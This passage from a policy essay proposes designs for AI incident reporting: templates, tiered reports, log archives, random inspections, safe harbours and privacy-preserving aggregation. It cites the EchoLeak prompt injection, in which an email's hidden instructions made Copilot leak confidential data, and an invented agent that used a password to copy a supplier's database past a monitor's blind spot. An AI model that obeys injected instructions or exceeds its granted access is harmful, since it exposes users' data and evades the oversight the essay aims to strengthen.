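If a template has required fields, a company that omits something leaves a visible blank. Sidhu and colleagues drafted such a template for AI incidents. It requires the dates when the incident began, when someone detected it, and when the system was working normally again. It also requires the model's name and version, who suffered harm and how, and what may have contributed. An ID links the first report to later ones, so a reader can see how the explanation changed.

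Separate dates would have shown immediately that Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip. The only date California's form collects is the incident date. The template, however, has no field for earlier alerts about the same problem, which both the invented summary and OpenAI's July announcement left out. A required question about such alerts would take almost no effort. A company could still lie in its answer, but it could no longer omit the subject.

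The main drawback is that reporters will fill a long form with guesses if it is due early. Sidhu and colleagues therefore ask at first only for what a reporter can reasonably know, and leave detailed causes to follow-up reports. Governments also have to agree on a form. The European Commission's draft focuses on identifying the product, while the OECD's framework gives more attention to how people were using it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a standardised framework that separate organisations could share.

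The wording of exemptions needs care too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes American state laws that excused companies from reporting stolen data if it was encrypted. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### Separate versions for different readers

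If everybody gets the same report, it has to be safe for the least trustworthy reader. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving full audit reports to company boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary or a redacted version. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying the detail according to whether a report is for the public, for people trying to reproduce the incident, or for a court.

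The invented case of the agent that copied a supplier's database could produce these versions:

| Detail | Regulator | Legislature, in confidence | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Named | Named | Not named |
| The monitor's blind spot | Full description | What it missed, and whether the company has fixed it | The same, once the company has fixed it |
| Two earlier alerts | The log entries | How staff dealt with them | That staff had dismissed two warnings |
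| The password and how the agent used it | On request, at the company | Left out | Left out |

The public version is short, but it keeps the two facts that the invented annual report lost.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a company with trade secrets loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and can give more sensitive material to a government with good information security. They would also let agencies pass anonymised findings to other developers, who may have overlooked the same problems.

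Writing several versions takes more work, and the versions can support different conclusions, as Anthropic's did on its speed-up. A public version can be less precise, but it shouldn't leave readers more confident than the full version would. Someone outside the company who has read both should confirm this, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 redactions.

### Keeping the raw record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes dividing information between a report and an archive kept by the company. The report would include the exact model version, basic facts about the agent's tools, and a redacted log. The archive would hold the complete logs, including prompts, reasoning and errors, and a history of changes to the system. Investigators could ask to see anything in the archive.

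EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that meant an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Outsiders couldn't tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had misclassified the instructions as the user's own or had classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two faults may need different repairs, and the logs could help investigators tell them apart.

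Storing logs costs money, and they contain users' private conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Some customers had agreements under which the company normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that a company extends when an investigation begins, and a longer period where an agent handles purchases or material about weapons, even if nobody has reported a problem. The privacy objection is much weaker for a company's own tests, where most of the well-known 2026 incidents happened, so a long compulsory retention period would be easiest to justify for those tests. GovAI wants governments to specify what developers must preserve.

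The archive should also include the model. Investigators may need to rerun an incident with the same version and settings, which they can't do if the company has deleted them.

Companies also need to show that nobody has edited the logs. Software can compute a short fingerprint from each new entry and the previous fingerprint, and the company can send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day. If anyone later changes an old entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprints the regulator holds. A thief who stole those fingerprints couldn't use them to read the entries. The method can't detect an event that was never logged.

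### Inspections and random checks

An archive helps a regulator only if the regulator has a right to read the records. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such right. The agency would not need to hold copies, because inspectors could read the logs at the company, as the NRC's inspectors read INPO's evaluations at nuclear plants. Ezell and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for models, with investigators working on site or through a restricted connection.

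Nobody could read everything, so inspectors would choose some summaries at random and compare them with the logs. Suppose a company files 40 summaries in a year and four of them leave out something important. The chance that an inspector who checks n of them finds at least one of the four is

1 − C(40 − n, 4) / C(40, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five checks give a 43% chance and ten give 70%. The company doesn't know which summaries the inspector will choose, so it has a reason to write all of them properly.

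Checking summaries can't uncover an incident that the company never summarised, so inspectors should also sample the alerts themselves and ask what happened to each one. It makes more sense to concentrate on severe alerts that staff closed as false alarms, which is where the invented company's two warnings were, than to sample purely at random. If two alerts out of 10,000 matter, checking 100 at random gives only about a 2% chance of finding either.

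Random checks need people who can interpret an agent's log, and they take up engineers' time. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify companies' claims against non-public information, and random checks can do part of that with relatively little work. At a bank such as JPMorgan, they could test the values traders assign to their positions, which tracing a total under BCBS 239 can't do.

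### Safe harbours for early reports

A legal safe harbour addresses the risk that a company will decide to report nothing at all, which templates can't do. GovAI recommends pilot schemes. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system.

IAPS also describes a payment, similar to a bond, that developers would make before joining and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. This would give a developer something to lose by staying silent, even if it thinks nobody will discover the incident. But somebody would have to judge good faith, which is hard when a developer files nothing for a year, because it may have had no incidents or may be hiding them.

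If a safe harbour covered everything a company reported, the company could escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it. A narrower rule would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. If OpenAI had filed its August account under such a rule, California could still have sued but would have needed to build its case from other records. The protection should not cover concealment or deliberate wrongdoing, much as protections in aviation do not cover deliberate violations.

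Outside researchers need protection from the companies whose models they test. Bommasani and colleagues explain that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so someone who finds a flaw risks losing access to the model or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues support one for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow established good practice.

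Legal protection may not be enough to make companies join a reporting system. NASA's aviation system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s, but a similar system that NASA runs for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers will be easier to persuade, since competition discourages them from sharing. They also point out that unions help run some aviation programmes but barely exist in AI. A voluntary safe harbour would probably work best alongside mandatory reporting of the most serious events.

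### Independent investigation

Even a candid company chooses what to investigate. OpenAI set the dates its outside investigators studied, so their investigation did not cover the warning in May. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU law does not currently require.

The NTSB is a good example to follow. It doesn't regulate airlines, and Wei and Heim explain that companies are more willing to take part because they get access to information about the accident. An AI version would need the power to demand records, because a developer might prefer not to know what an investigation would find. It would also need to publish early findings, as the NTSB does, because an AI company might replace the model several times before a final report came out.

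Auditors can do similar work before anything goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to soon reach the second level, where auditors have deeper access and review the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

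Auditors who depend on a company for their fees may hesitate to criticise it. The proposed protections include standard contracts, a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and disclosure of financial ties. A separate body would check the auditors. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if any of them stopped being true, so readers wouldn't rely on an audit of a system that had since changed.

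### Computing a total without revealing the figures

Secure multiparty computation lets several companies calculate a joint total without showing their own figures to anyone, including the regulator. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) designed a version for financial firms in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*. Regulators had lacked figures on total risk before the 2007–2009 crisis, partly because firms treated their own exposures as trade secrets.

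In one example, three firms hold the secret numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each firm privately sends a random number to each of the others. Each firm then adds the numbers it received to its secret, subtracts the numbers it sent, and publishes the result. The arithmetic wraps around at 3, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock.

| Firm | Secret | Received | Sent | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 + 0.3 | 1.4 + 2.1 | 1.0 (from −2.0) |
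| 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 + 2.9 | 1.1 + 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 + 2.3 | 0.3 + 2.9 | 1.5 |

The published numbers add up to 3.6, which wraps around to 0.6, the correct total. Each random number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If everyone follows the steps, the published numbers reveal only the sum of the secrets.

The method can also measure concentration, so it could answer the first section's question of whether one developer had at least three of the four incidents. The developers would run the calculation on the squares of their incident counts. If one had three incidents and another had one, the total would be 9 + 1 = 10. The possible totals are 4, 6, 8, 10 and 16, and only 10 and 16 mean that one developer had at least three. The regulator would learn whether there was such a developer, but not which one it was.

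Companies have used a related system called SCRAM to pool data on their losses from cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that firms had often refused to give such figures to a trusted third party, because someone might steal or accidentally disclose them. SCRAM works on encrypted data, and each participant has to help decrypt the result. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*, failure to prevent malware attacks was among the costliest weaknesses, with total losses above $1 million. *Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics* extends the approach to stress tests of linked financial firms.

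The computation cannot detect a false input. If the third firm enters 0.1 instead of 0.3, it publishes 1.3 instead of 1.5 and the total falls to 0.4. Nobody can tell, because both published numbers look equally random. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no guarantee that the individual inputs are truthful", and would keep random examinations and severe penalties for misleading disclosures.

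They also argue that firms would have little reason to lie, since their figures stay private. That seems right when a figure would embarrass only the firm that reported it. But AI developers may all want a low total if a high one could bring stricter rules. A company with poor monitoring could also enter zero in good faith.

In a small group, the total itself can also reveal a company's figure. If two of three developers share their figures with each other, they can subtract them from the total and learn the third's. With only a handful of frontier developers, the method is probably most useful for figures they wouldn't give even to a regulator, such as details of computing use. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, in which software would analyse material too sensitive for a company to share directly.

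### Adding noise to published counts

Differential privacy protects companies from people who read the published total. The agency adds a random number to the true count. The method guarantees that, for any result the agency might publish,

P(result with a developer's incidents) ≤ e^ε × P(result without them)

and that the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The privacy level ε sets how strong the protection is, and a smaller ε protects more. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including a developer's incidents can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A reader therefore learns little about whether that developer had any.

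The usual noise follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale, b, is the largest change one developer could make to the count, divided by ε. To hide any developer with up to five incidents at ε = 1, b has to be 5. The chance that the noise is at least t in either direction is e^(−t/b). With a true total of four incidents, the chance that the noise is at least as large as the total is

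e^(−4/5) = 0.45

or 45%. About 22% of the time, the published figure would be zero or negative. A legislator couldn't use it to tell a quiet year from a bad one.

Weaker protection doesn't solve the problem. At ε = 5, the noise would be four or more less than 2% of the time, but one developer's incidents could make a result up to 148 times as likely.

In a system with 100,000 reports a year, the same noise is negligible, because its average size of 5 is only 0.005% of the total. In aviation, however, noise this small would hide a pilot who had filed five reports but not an airline whose staff had filed 5,000. Hiding the airline would take noise averaging 5% of the total.

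Pustozerova and colleagues discuss this method for AI security reports. It could work well for complaints from millions of chatbot users, but it is a poor choice for serious incidents at a few frontier developers. An exact count of those incidents would be far more useful, even if some readers could guess which companies it included.

### Choosing the categories

Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A system with broad categories might put both under collisions that caused injury, although engineers would need to fix different things. It might even give both the same technical cause, "distribution shift", meaning that conditions differed from those in the training data.

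Finer categories would separate the crashes but could expose companies. If a form offers five types of harm, four causes and three settings, there are 60 possible combinations. Twelve incidents would leave at least 48 of them empty, and many of the rest would contain a single incident that a rival might recognise. Small counts are also a problem for differential privacy, because noise of scale 5 added to every combination would hide a count of one. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that rare combinations can disappear in this way.

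A regulator could put narrow categories inside broad ones, record each incident under a narrow category, and publish only the broad one until enough companies had reported incidents of that kind. The rule should count companies as well as reports, because ten reports from one company don't hide that company's identity. Sidhu and colleagues also want reports to be machine-readable, so that analysts can reclassify old incidents when better categories appear. That requires someone to keep the original descriptions, since a category code alone lacks the detail needed to place an incident in a narrower category.

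A minimum count for publication is dangerous for rare disasters because it would suppress the first case of a new and serious failure, the one other developers most need to know about. An agency should publish a short account of such an event once it is safe to do so, even if readers can work out whose model was involved. This may make some companies less candid, which is a reason to make reporting of these events compulsory.

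### Leaks, staffing and punishment

Companies can reasonably fear that a regulator will leak their secrets, and a central store of those secrets would attract spies. Leaving the logs with the company and inspecting them there removes much of this risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists they hire to test their security. AI developers could ask for similar controls, such as letting only a few inspectors, bound by a confidentiality agreement, see the most sensitive records on site.

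Staffing is a harder problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running America's compulsory cyber-incident reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably far greater. That system covers many more companies than an AI one would, but AI inspectors would need rarer skills. The Frontier Model Forum wants agencies to build their capacity to respond while they introduce reporting duties. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a narrow set of harms and widen it as the agency learns. Random checks also suit a small agency, since even a few give companies a reason to report accurately.

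Reports also need to reach the right people. The US Coast Guard runs a single centre that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each to the responsible agency. A similar centre for AI would spare companies from filing several versions of the same report and help agencies avoid counting an incident more than once.

The third objection is that regulators will use honest reports to punish companies. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the two aims require different designs. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. A body without regulatory powers could receive reports of near misses and early warnings, while a regulator could receive compulsory reports of serious harm. The non-regulatory body should know who sent each report, even if it keeps the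 name confidential, because it is hard to ask further questions about an anonymous report.

Giving up punishment altogether would be a mistake. Wei and Heim cite research finding that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement discouraged careless security. Regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make their own oversight look bad, as managers at Reagan National's control tower did. A separate body would have less reason to discourage such reports.
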